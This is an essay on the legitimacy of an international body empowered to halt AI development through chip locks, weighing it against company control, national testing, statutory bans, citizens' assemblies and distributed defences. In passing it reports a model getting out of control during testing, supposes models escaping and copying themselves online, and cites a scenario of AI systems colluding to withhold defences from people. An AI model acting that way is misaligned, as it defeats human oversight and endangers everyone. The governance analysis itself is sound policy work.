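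Leaving national governments to carry out each halt would often fail to bring a halt body down to the medium level, because Scherz treats a decision as applying directly if states have no real political or economic choice about carrying it out. A small country that would lose its chip supply by refusing has no such choice. Founders also could not lower the standard by calling the body a technical signing service, because Scherz goes by an institution's actual power rather than the description in its documents.

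Scherz demands more of powerful institutions because they can restrict how people live. She is writing about institutions that make rules, and a lock is not exactly a rule, but her reason still applies because a lock leaves people less choice than a rule, which they can at least break.

Scherz leaves a problem open at the highest level. Her model of representation is an association of democratic states, and she says that powerful institutions with both democratic and undemocratic members need further discussion. A halt body that excluded China would leave one of the leading AI countries free to carry on, but one that included China would be a mixed institution of this kind, for which she has no finished standard.

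Estlund rejects the argument that the standard for a halt body must be lowered because governments will never give ordinary people everywhere a real say in it. An employee will almost certainly never dance like a chicken in front of her boss, but she easily could, and the same is true of many things that morality requires. Only an inability to meet a standard would count against it. Buchanan and Keohane's case against requiring global democracy withstands this objection somewhat better, because they argue that the preconditions for global democracy do not exist, which is closer to a claim about what people cannot do. Anyone who sides with Estlund has to accept that no institution might have the right to order a halt at a dangerous moment, simply because governments had chosen not to create one that qualified.

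### A liberty to build and a right to rule

Some critics would reject the comparison between developers and a halt body. A company that trains a model claims only a *liberty*, meaning that it does no wrong by training the model and needs nobody's permission. A halt body claims a *normative power*, the ability to change what other people have a duty to do. Scherz defines legitimacy as a power of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* treats it as a key question whether institutions created by treaty have this power or only a liberty to issue directives and try to make states comply.

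If the critics are right, comparing the legitimacy of developers and a halt body is like comparing the legitimacy of a cyclist and a traffic court. A cyclist can be faulted for riding dangerously, but she does not need an electorate's approval to ride. Developers' lack of consent and accountability would likewise be real but irrelevant, because they never needed the credentials of a ruler.

A halt body could try to put itself on the same scale by also claiming only a liberty, on the grounds that its members are free to sign or not. But it would then lose what it most needs, which is a duty on others to comply. An operator would do no wrong by disabling the lock, and neither would a manufacturer who sold chips without one.

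The developers are also claiming more than it may seem. In her Tanner Lectures, which open with *When the Market Was “Left”*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that a property right is more than a freedom to use something. If one person owns a field, everyone else has a duty to keep off it unless she lets them in, and the state will enforce that duty. Developers likewise rely on police and courts to keep people out of their data centres, including those whom their work may endanger. Those people can fairly ask what justifies this arrangement, although it does not require them to obey the developers.

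A broader reply comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known recent defender is Philip Pettit. It defines *domination* as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives when those people do not share control over it. Anderson's example is an absolute monarch's favourite, who has money and privileges but whom the monarch could imprison on a whim. The favourite is unfree even if the monarch never does so, is good-natured, and declares that he claims no authority over his friends. For the same reason, Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if necessary does not answer the republican complaint, even if it is sincere.

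Anderson uses this idea to criticise employers. She calls a government *private* when it can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, while treating its decisions as none of their business. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had denied that firms have such authority, comparing an employer who fires a worker to a shopper who changes grocers. Anderson answers that this is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her answer matters here because developers might also describe a power over others as merely their own freedom.

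Anderson's account applies directly to developers' employees. An engineer who refuses to work on a model she considers dangerous may lose her job, and under the default American rule her employer does not have to give a reason. The account applies much less well to a farmer in Peru, because a developer gives him no orders and cannot punish him, even if it treats the risk to his life as none of his business. In a later preface to EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, Anderson describes her claim as one about employers' power over employees under American law, so her work gives little support to the idea that AI companies govern the world.

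Her account of privacy applies more widely. A matter can be private from some people but not others, as a club's finances may be private from outsiders but are its members' business. It is hard to see how a gamble with the farmer's life could be only the developer's business. Scherz's distinction between people subject to an institution's rules and people merely affected by them also supports the farmer's objection. She thinks having no say is usually less serious for those who are only affected, but that drastic effects on them still count against the institution. She is writing about political institutions, but the same reasoning would allow the farmer to object to a catastrophic risk without showing that the company rules him.

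Domination requires only a capacity to interfere, so it covers more cases than private government does, but it still fits accidents awkwardly. A company that loses control of its model has not imposed its will on anyone. A republican could answer that the company did choose how much risk to run, and everyone else had to live with that choice. That is a serious complaint, though being exposed to a risk someone else chose is not quite the same as living under a master. Domination much better describes the danger that one company will get so far ahead that it can dictate to everyone else.

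Pettit and Anderson therefore provide a way to compare developers with a halt body after all, by asking how much unchecked power each has over other people. Buterin's halt body does badly in this comparison because each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing by itself. Everyone who relied on that computing would be at that body's mercy, even if it signed every week for twenty years. Anderson's remedy for private government is to limit what the private governors may do, which can leave people freer overall. A national law that protected engineers who refused dangerous work would limit developers in this way without giving anyone the power to switch off the world's chips.

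## The view that developers should keep the decision

A law that protected engineers who refused dangerous work would still leave developers to decide what to build and when to release it. Many critics of a halt body think developers should keep those decisions, though few claim that companies may endanger people as they please. They argue that elected governments already have authority over the companies, and that stopping AI would do more harm than letting it continue.

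### Permission from elected governments

Defenders of company control can answer premise 3, the claim that developers have neither consent nor accountability, by pointing to the law. A brewery can open without a vote of the townspeople because an elected parliament has already decided what breweries may do. Similarly, a legislature that could forbid training a dangerous model but does not has allowed it, and its members answer to voters. On this view, a halt body would overrule those voters as well as the companies.

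The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the US government can stop companies from selling products it considers unsafe, and could shut down work on more advanced models until they met its standards. It has already used some of this power. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks. Because the government can do this, it bears some responsibility for the models it does not restrict. But Fortune also described a policy with few rules and little transparency, so voters would have struggled to tell what their government was permitting, or why.

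Inferring approval from a legislature's silence is also risky. Legislators may approve of what companies are doing, but they may also disagree about the remedy or expect another branch of government to block it. In 2025 the federal government briefly looked likely to stop the American states from regulating AI, to give Congress time to write a national framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) recounts how the proposal quickly gained momentum and then failed. Politicians who wanted no regulation at all would probably not have left the states free to regulate.

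Londono (2026) wrote *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, after the November 2026 elections. Londono said that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI rules. Any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. A lawful veto is still an exercise of public authority, but it would reflect what one elected official wanted rather than what the legislature wanted.

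Governments may also just be slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads a leading AI developer, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. If he is right, companies cannot treat each month without a new law as further permission.

The argument is weakest outside the host country. A state can license a factory on its border, but it cannot waive the complaints of people downwind in the next country. Bostrom points out that other governments can regulate the AI products sold in their own territory. But a Peruvian ban on a chatbot would not protect Peruvians from a model that escaped human control in California. The best answer is that countries often deal with cross-border dangers through diplomacy, and that Peru can take its complaint to Washington. That is true, but it means governments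 should settle the level of risk between them, and a treaty creating a halt body would be one way to do that.

### What a delay would cost

A halt would also deprive people of possible cures without their consent. Bostrom, for many years a leading voice on the danger of human extinction, has tried to measure this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure most of what kills them. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

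His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 percent. If AI extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

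Since people could also wait while researchers made AI safer, Bostrom next asks how long a delay would be worthwhile. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast safety research shrinks the risk. At that point, another year's delay would cost as many expected years of life as it saved. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, that point comes at a risk of about 19 percent. If it removes half, it comes at about 3 percent. Some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows.

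| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the year before, and safety research makes no progress, a 50 percent risk is never acceptable. Bostrom's model also assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start. The actual rate is less than 1 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are still some way from old age. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the real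 death rate, the eight-month delay in the table's second row would grow to several years.

In his more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research is most productive just after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause at that stage lasts between about four months and 1.3 years in seven of his eight scenarios. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

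This is surprisingly close to Buterin's one or two years at a critical moment. Bostrom worries more about how a pause would work in practice. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that they needed. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly and dangerously when it ended. He thinks an international ban would be especially likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. An international body might also keep choosing to wait because the people running it were neither old nor ill. Buterin's design adds to this danger by requiring three signatures. Its lock would also switch off most of the computing that researchers would need to study the new system, and in Bostrom's model that study is what makes a pause at that stage so useful.

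Bostrom's preferred kind of pause would leave the decision with a company. The leading developer would use its lead to take extra precautions and resume when a competitor caught up, so nobody would need to build an enforcement system. But he also says that any lead is currently a few months, and that it is unclear who is ahead. Several of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year, which no developer could manage alone without losing its lead.

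In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have her own operation, but a developer that launched superintelligence would be operating on everybody. Haggstrom thinks that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that many people would risk their lives for a chance of living to a thousand, and he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out.

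Bostrom can reply that he drew no policy conclusion from his models. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom should still answer for what he chose to study, but that does not make the models wrong. The models give old, ill and poor people in particular a serious reason to want AI sooner, but this does not mean those people have consented.

Defenders of company control can reply to the demand for consent that nobody has voted for a halt either. But if people were entitled to AI's benefits as early as possible, a developer that held back a model for its own reasons would wrong them too, and few defenders of company discretion believe that. A more plausible version of the argument is that stopping a doctor who is willing to treat a patient is worse than being a doctor who stays at home. This is a good reason not to halt AI carelessly, but it is weaker if the treatment endangers everyone else in the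 building. It is stronger for AI services that a hospital already uses than for medicines nobody has discovered yet.

### Whether a halt protects the leading companies

Some opponents of AI controls suspect that the leading developers want them to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, later quoted his objection to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing a model or selling advanced chips anywhere in the world. On that occasion he thought Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep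 competitors out.

Licences can protect large companies, whatever the motive behind them. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares an AI pause to India's License Raj, the decades when Indian businesses needed government permits for much of what they did. Big firms hired lawyers and made friends in government, and small firms stayed small. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that critics of the slowdown developers discussed in September thought it would similarly strengthen the leading companies just as many others were trying to catch up.

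Cato's own response that month, Huddleston's (2026) *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argued more broadly that people have found better ways to balance technology's risks than shutting down innovation. Koopman and Frazier, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, add that people can design institutions only for a technology they understand, and that understanding it requires building and using it. Their objection applies less to Buterin's lock than to a moratorium that starts today, since the lock would let development continue until the critical moment. But governments would still have to write the rules for using the lock before they had seen the danger.

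Sacks mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that the rules would exempt smaller firms. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, adds that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Indian permits helped large firms because an official could grant one to a favoured company and refuse its competitor. Unlike a licence, a halt doesn't allow that choice, because Buterin's signatures unlock every chip or none.

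A halt could still unintentionally favour the leading developers. They would keep their trained models, staff and savings, while a start-up with eight months of funding would not survive a two-year halt. But the leaders could not extend their advantage during the halt, which would matter a lot if AI capability grows faster than exponentially. A short halt would probably do little to entrench them, but repeated renewals could entrench them substantially.

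Distrust of the leading companies is also an odd reason to leave the decision in their hands. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by asking whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Anyone who suspects such a company's motives when it asks for rules should be equally suspicious when it decides how much risk to take.

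Sacks could answer that he wants many companies to compete without asking permission, with none in charge. But then nobody decides how much risk the world runs in total. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single developer thinks it can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all stopped. Although developers supposedly already control the decision to slow down, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development.

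### Rivals who would not stop

The same problem exists between countries. In July 2026 the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* pointed to two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, that nearly matched the leading American ones at a lower cost. It concluded that China had almost caught up and that Americans should give up their "fashionable AI fears". In August, after a frontier model got out of control during testing, the Cato Institute (2026) made a related argument about security. It took the danger seriously but wanted developers to improve their test environments instead of pausing. It argued that a pause would eventually let attackers catch up with defenders, who had a technological lead.

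This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that covers every country, which is what Buterin proposed. Some experts quoted by Fortune suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with mutual limits and ways to check compliance. If China really has caught up, the United States would have little lead to give up under such an agreement. Bostrom thinks that if the two countries were level as dangerous systems approached, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

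But he also warns that some countries might cheat in secret, and that accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. A lock would achieve little unless China put it in the chips it makes for itself, and an appeal from an American company may not persuade China to do so. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai presented Anthropic's call for a global pause as the latest step in the company's long effort to build up its policy position. The centre judged that the public and the industry had received the call less warmly than Anthropic had hoped.

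If China refused to join, a halt body might be unable to do its job, and would then fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit. This would be a good reason not to create it, but it would not give developers the right to decide for everyone else, even if they are correct that it is dangerous for one developer to stop alone.

### Shares instead of a switch

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom describes how companies could keep the decision while more of the world gained a say in it. Under *open global investment*, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Some shares might carry more votes than others, and any one foreign country's ownership could be limited to perhaps 20 percent. Rival countries would then profit from the companies'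 success and have less reason to race or sabotage them. Bostrom considers the present situation an imperfect version of this model, and says his conviction in the model is not very high.

Bostrom defends the model much as Keohane defended imperfect governments, by asking "compared to what?" Poor people could buy few shares, but they might have even less influence under the realistic alternatives. If the United States nationalised AGI development, the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere would have no stake. Bostrom also compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal share in a nationalised project, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He roughly estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

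That makes open investment a little more equal than nationalisation, though still far from equal. This comparison also covers only who would receive the profits and votes, not who would bear the risk. A catastrophe could kill a Peruvian farmer as easily as a billionaire, but the billionaire would have far more votes on whether to risk it. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, which would help if they bought enough to outvote investors who cared mainly about profit.

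The comparison also weakens the argument that host governments have authorised the companies. If the American government's permission were enough, it would not matter that nationalisation excluded everyone else. Bostrom also admits that ordinary regulation could not keep up if AI advanced very quickly, so the outcome would depend heavily on the values and competence of a few individuals. He suggests placing officials inside the company or having a board monitor it continuously. These measures would keep the government better informed but would not give foreigners a vote.

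Bostrom's conclusion favours companies partly because he compares them with other ways of *building* AGI, such as a national project or an international laboratory. Some of his objections to an international project would also apply to a halt body, especially that governments might need years to agree on a treaty. Others would not, because a halt body would not have to run a competitive laboratory or keep its research secret with staff from nearly 200 countries. His model also allows for international bodies that set standards, monitor companies or enforce rules. Someone could therefore prefer that companies rather than governments build AGI and still want a halt body that could stop them.

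He even mentions a remote switch to protect foreign investors if the United States broke its promises. Several parties would hold keys, and they could disable critical AI hardware if enough of them agreed that certain conditions had been met. Unlike with Buterin's lock, the chips would keep running by default, and no single key-holder could cause a halt or block one. Countries that had already agreed to such a switch to protect their investments could add a safety emergency to the conditions for using it.

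## The view that there are better options than either

The shared switch that Bostrom mentions is an alternative both to leaving AI risk to the companies and to having three bodies that can each stop the world's data centres. Critics of premise 2 say that the argument from the alternative ignores arrangements like this and so offers a false choice. A council that wants to demolish a street to dig a flood channel cannot defend the plan just by saying that the town floods, because a higher river wall might be enough. Likewise, a halt body could be far better than companies acting alone and still be worse than something else governments could do.

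Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit supports these critics, because a halt body *H* passes it only if

benefit(*H*) ≥ highest benefit(*A*) − *m*

where *A* ranges over all the feasible, accessible and morally acceptable alternatives, and *m* is how far an institution may fall short of the best of them. Adding an option to the list can raise the highest benefit but never lower it. A halt body that passes against the companies may therefore fail against the full list.

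The requirement of moral acceptability is another problem for defenders of the halt body. If developers endanger everyone without consent or accountability, as premise 3 claims, company control may not be morally acceptable. In that case, being better than company control doesn't count in a halt body's favor on this test. The companies' faults might still support the halt body under Buchanan and Keohane's exception for grim outcomes, but that exception applies only when no alternative institution is feasible.

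The critics still need to name a better option. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained that a handful of executives and officials were making decisions about AI in backroom meetings, and that few people had described a more democratic arrangement. The critics can at least compare five proposals from 2025 and 2026.

### National testing and a national ban

In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made. He wants the United States to regulate them roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block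 or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for those four dangers. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism, a real concern after the Trump administration's selective releases.

Aviation also shows where national testing falls short. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. Each regulator could keep the aircraft out of its own airspace, so none needed a world authority. No country could keep out a model that had escaped from a foreign laboratory and was copying itself across the internet. The proposal also focuses on release, but a model can get out of control while its developer is still testing it, as one did in 2026.

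Amodei proposes addressing dangers abroad through a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips with one another and deny them to everyone else. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Denying chips could slow a Chinese project, but the coalition could not order it to stop, and China might conclude that slowing down voluntarily was too risky. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher measures, but he thinks designing those measures now would be a mistake. A defender of the halt body would answer that locks have to be built into the chips before an emergency starts.

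Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern it, and proposes principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the essay met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) noted that AI legislation had largely stalled but that the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, could push a bill through. The White House might still resist one.

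A statutory ban would leave officials less to judge. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made the general case for prohibition that month in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

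If a ban worked, nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether an alarm was real, because Congress would already have decided what companies may not build. Courts could correct officials who misapplied the law, and a later Congress could repeal it. Within the United States, this gives a ban a much better claim to authority than a missing signature from an international body would have.

It is hard to define what to ban, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The law has to rely on earlier signs of one, which useful products may also show. The libertarian magazine *Reason* attacked the Act in November 2026 under the headline "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would also be hard to define, because an engineer who uses a chatbot to fix a training program is already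 getting some help from AI in building AI. The larger problem is that an American law would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai, so the United States would be stopping alone unless other countries passed similar laws.

### Duties that states may already have

A country may be able to object to a dangerous project abroad without a new treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the *precautionary principle*, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. If this is a general principle of international law, as they believe, it applies even to states that never signed an AI treaty. They combine it with the human right to life, which they think requires governments to protect people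 from deadly threats as well as not kill them.

This argument does not depend on a high probability of catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk unclear, not high, and that the principle exists for exactly this situation. They also find that no current framework deals with the danger. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate certain systems safely, but does not address the possibility of a system escaping human control.

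The argument's weak point is the legal status of precaution. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, argued in a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef that precaution was only an approach to policy and not a rule of international law. A less ambitious argument relies on *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable care that activities on one's territory do not harm other countries. According to an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, international law arguably imposes this kind of duty on states that allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

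Either duty would help the Peruvian farmer, because Peru could tell Washington that it was breaking the law, not just being a bad neighbour. But each government would still decide for itself what reasonable care required, unless it had agreed to let somebody else judge. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. A tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and imposed controls on the smelter, but it could do so only because both governments had agreed to arbitration. The United States and China do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Peru usually could not take either country there without that country's consent.

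A tribunal would also be slow. Arbitrators can assess the value of a spoiled harvest afterwards, but compensation would be useless after an AI catastrophe. Existing duties therefore give governments a strong reason to build something that can act in advance. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton respond to technology companies' September warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

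### A citizens' assembly for the world

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, think countries and companies could slow down together without a world authority to force them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and governments. Citizens' assemblies usually consist of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and then deliberate.

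Their case depends on what kind of race AI developers are in. Landemore and Tang see it as a *stag hunt*, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's, while others see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each is tempted by a passing hare, which one person can catch alone. No hunter prefers the hare, so each chases it only if he expects someone else to leave. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country could gain by racing on.

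Whether a developer should slow down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a developer, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while others race is worth nothing. The developer should then slow down only if the chance that everyone else will do so is above 60 percent. If it has five rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent (0.9⁵), so it should race. If inspections raised each rival's reliability to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 77 percent, and the developer should slow down.

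Landemore and Tang therefore want a way to check what each developer is doing and a witness whom every side believes. There has been some progress on the first. When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, he promised independent evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic's systems that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. But evaluators whom a company engages and who apply its risk thresholds will not reassure its rivals, let alone the Chinese government. An independent assembly might be a more credible witness.

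This solution works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, each developer would do better by racing whatever the others did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. He rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They are right if the danger is as great as many developers say, but the American and Chinese governments would have to believe it too.

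An assembly would also have less authority than its membership suggests. Its members might resemble the world's population, but that population would not have chosen them and could not remove them. Members from dictatorships might be afraid to disagree with their governments in public. The assembly also could not switch off any AI system. If it announced that a company was breaking its promise, other companies could start racing again, which would punish the offender but also bring back the danger.

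### Defences and models in many hands

All these proposals try to control the most dangerous projects, but Buterin's November 2026 essay focuses more on preventing any one project from dominating everyone else. It responds to *Against SURA*, in which Scott Alexander criticised the idea that worried employees should "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" by leaving their companies and going public. Alexander wanted to keep open the option of safety-minded companies racing, which he called Plan C.

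Buterin objects to Plan C with an idea he learned from Alexander. In an older essay, Alexander called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everybody. Buterin thinks racing to build powerful AI is like violence in this respect. If each of several laboratories decided that it was the responsible one, it would see the others' progress as a threat. According to EconoTimes, he also fears that the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and shrink the group of people each laboratory trusted.

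Alexander's position is closer to support for a halt body than this suggests. He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), and Plan C is for a world where governments have failed to agree on one. But if EconoTimes summarises Buterin's description correctly, the winning company in Plan C would halt its rivals' work worldwide. That would give a private company the power of a halt body without even a three-signature requirement to restrain it.

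Buterin would instead distribute both defensive tools and the models themselves widely. Hospitals in Peru could use a freely available model to find security flaws in their software before an attacker did, without asking a company in California for access. Nobody would have to decide for the whole world whether a model was safe enough. Governments could still make rules for their own territory, but once a developer had published a model's weights, no authority could recall every copy.

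This is a good protection against domination but a doubtful one against a runaway AI. A commenter under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* pointed out that advanced AI would produce the defences, and that if the best systems were working together against people, they could simply not produce them. Systems from many independent makers might be less likely to fail in the same way, so the objection is weaker in the world Buterin wants than in one where a few companies supply everyone. Defence also does not always keep up with attack, which is a harder problem. Amodei observes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, where giving both sides the same model could make everyone less safe.

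Buterin's *transparent sandbox* would split a model's weights across several countries, which has the opposite effect from publishing them. If no country held a complete copy, the model could run only while all of them cooperated. Any one of them could stop it, much as any one of the three bodies could stop the world's chips under his earlier scheme. This power would be much narrower, since a hospital using a different model would be unaffected, but it would cover only projects whose developers had agreed to split their weights.

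### Which options could be ready in time

Defenders of the halt body can reply that a better option is a reason to reject the body only if that option can be in place before the danger arrives. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, thinks a full global citizens' assembly would be the right answer if people had a few years, but accepts that there may not be time for one. Amodei thinks AI could match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. Governments might also have fewer options later than they do now.

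The reply is correct, but it applies to the halt body too. Governments would have to agree on a treaty and choose the three bodies, and manufacturers in several countries would have to redesign their chips. Unlocked chips already in data centres would keep running until their owners replaced them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition for an international framework, now has 1,386 signatures. It says that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier.

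Under Scherz's rule of counting only clearly feasible options, company control might be the only one left. It seems better to weigh each option by its chance of being ready in time. Suppose a halt body would remove 80 percent of the danger but has a 10 percent chance of existing in time, while national testing would remove 20 percent but has a 50 percent chance. On average, the halt body removes 8 percent of the danger and testing removes 10. Nobody knows the real figures, but a modest national law could plausibly remove more danger on average than a far more powerful international body because it is easier to pass.

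This calculation favours the halt body more if people expect the danger to arrive later, or if testing would do almost nothing about projects abroad. It also assumes that a government must choose between the two, although one could pass a testing law this year while negotiating a treaty. The risk of pursuing both is that a testing law might persuade legislators that they had already solved the problem.

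### Replacing a halt body or authorising one

Several of the five proposals, including a citizens' assembly, could also give a halt body some of the authority it lacks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which does not usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. The article cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals. The Convention took about nine months, which is far too long for an emergency but not for setting the conditions of a halt beforehand. President Macron rejected some of its proposals and his government weakened others, so a treaty would have to specify what happens if governments dislike an assembly's answer.

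A world assembly could decide how much risk justified a halt, and national testers could supply the evidence that a model had exceeded that level. Legislatures could write the halt into their own laws, which would give operators a familiar legal reason to comply, and states could agree in advance to let a tribunal review the decision to halt. The halt body would then carry out a policy that others had made. That would be a much better answer to Estlund's question about what makes it the boss than the expertise of its staff.

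Buterin's plan to spread defences is harder to combine with a halt body. The plan could make a halt less necessary by making people harder to attack, but publishing powerful models would make a halt less effective if those models could run on equipment without the lock.

The false-choice objection is therefore much stronger against some halt bodies than others. It counts against a halt body that nobody has authorised if governments could have created a similar one with conditions set by an assembly, outside evidence and a right of appeal. That better body is as much an alternative as the companies are, and would usually be the strongest one. The objection does not show that national testing or a ban could replace a halt body, because neither could stop a dangerous project in a country that refused to cooperate.

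| Option | Who would decide | Who could overrule them | Could it stop a project abroad? | Relation to a halt body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National testing (Amodei) | A government, using outside tests | Its courts and legislature | No, but denying chips could slow it | Could supply evidence |
| Statutory ban (Sanders and Casar) | A legislature, in advance | Courts or a later legislature | Not without similar laws there | Could put a halt into national law |
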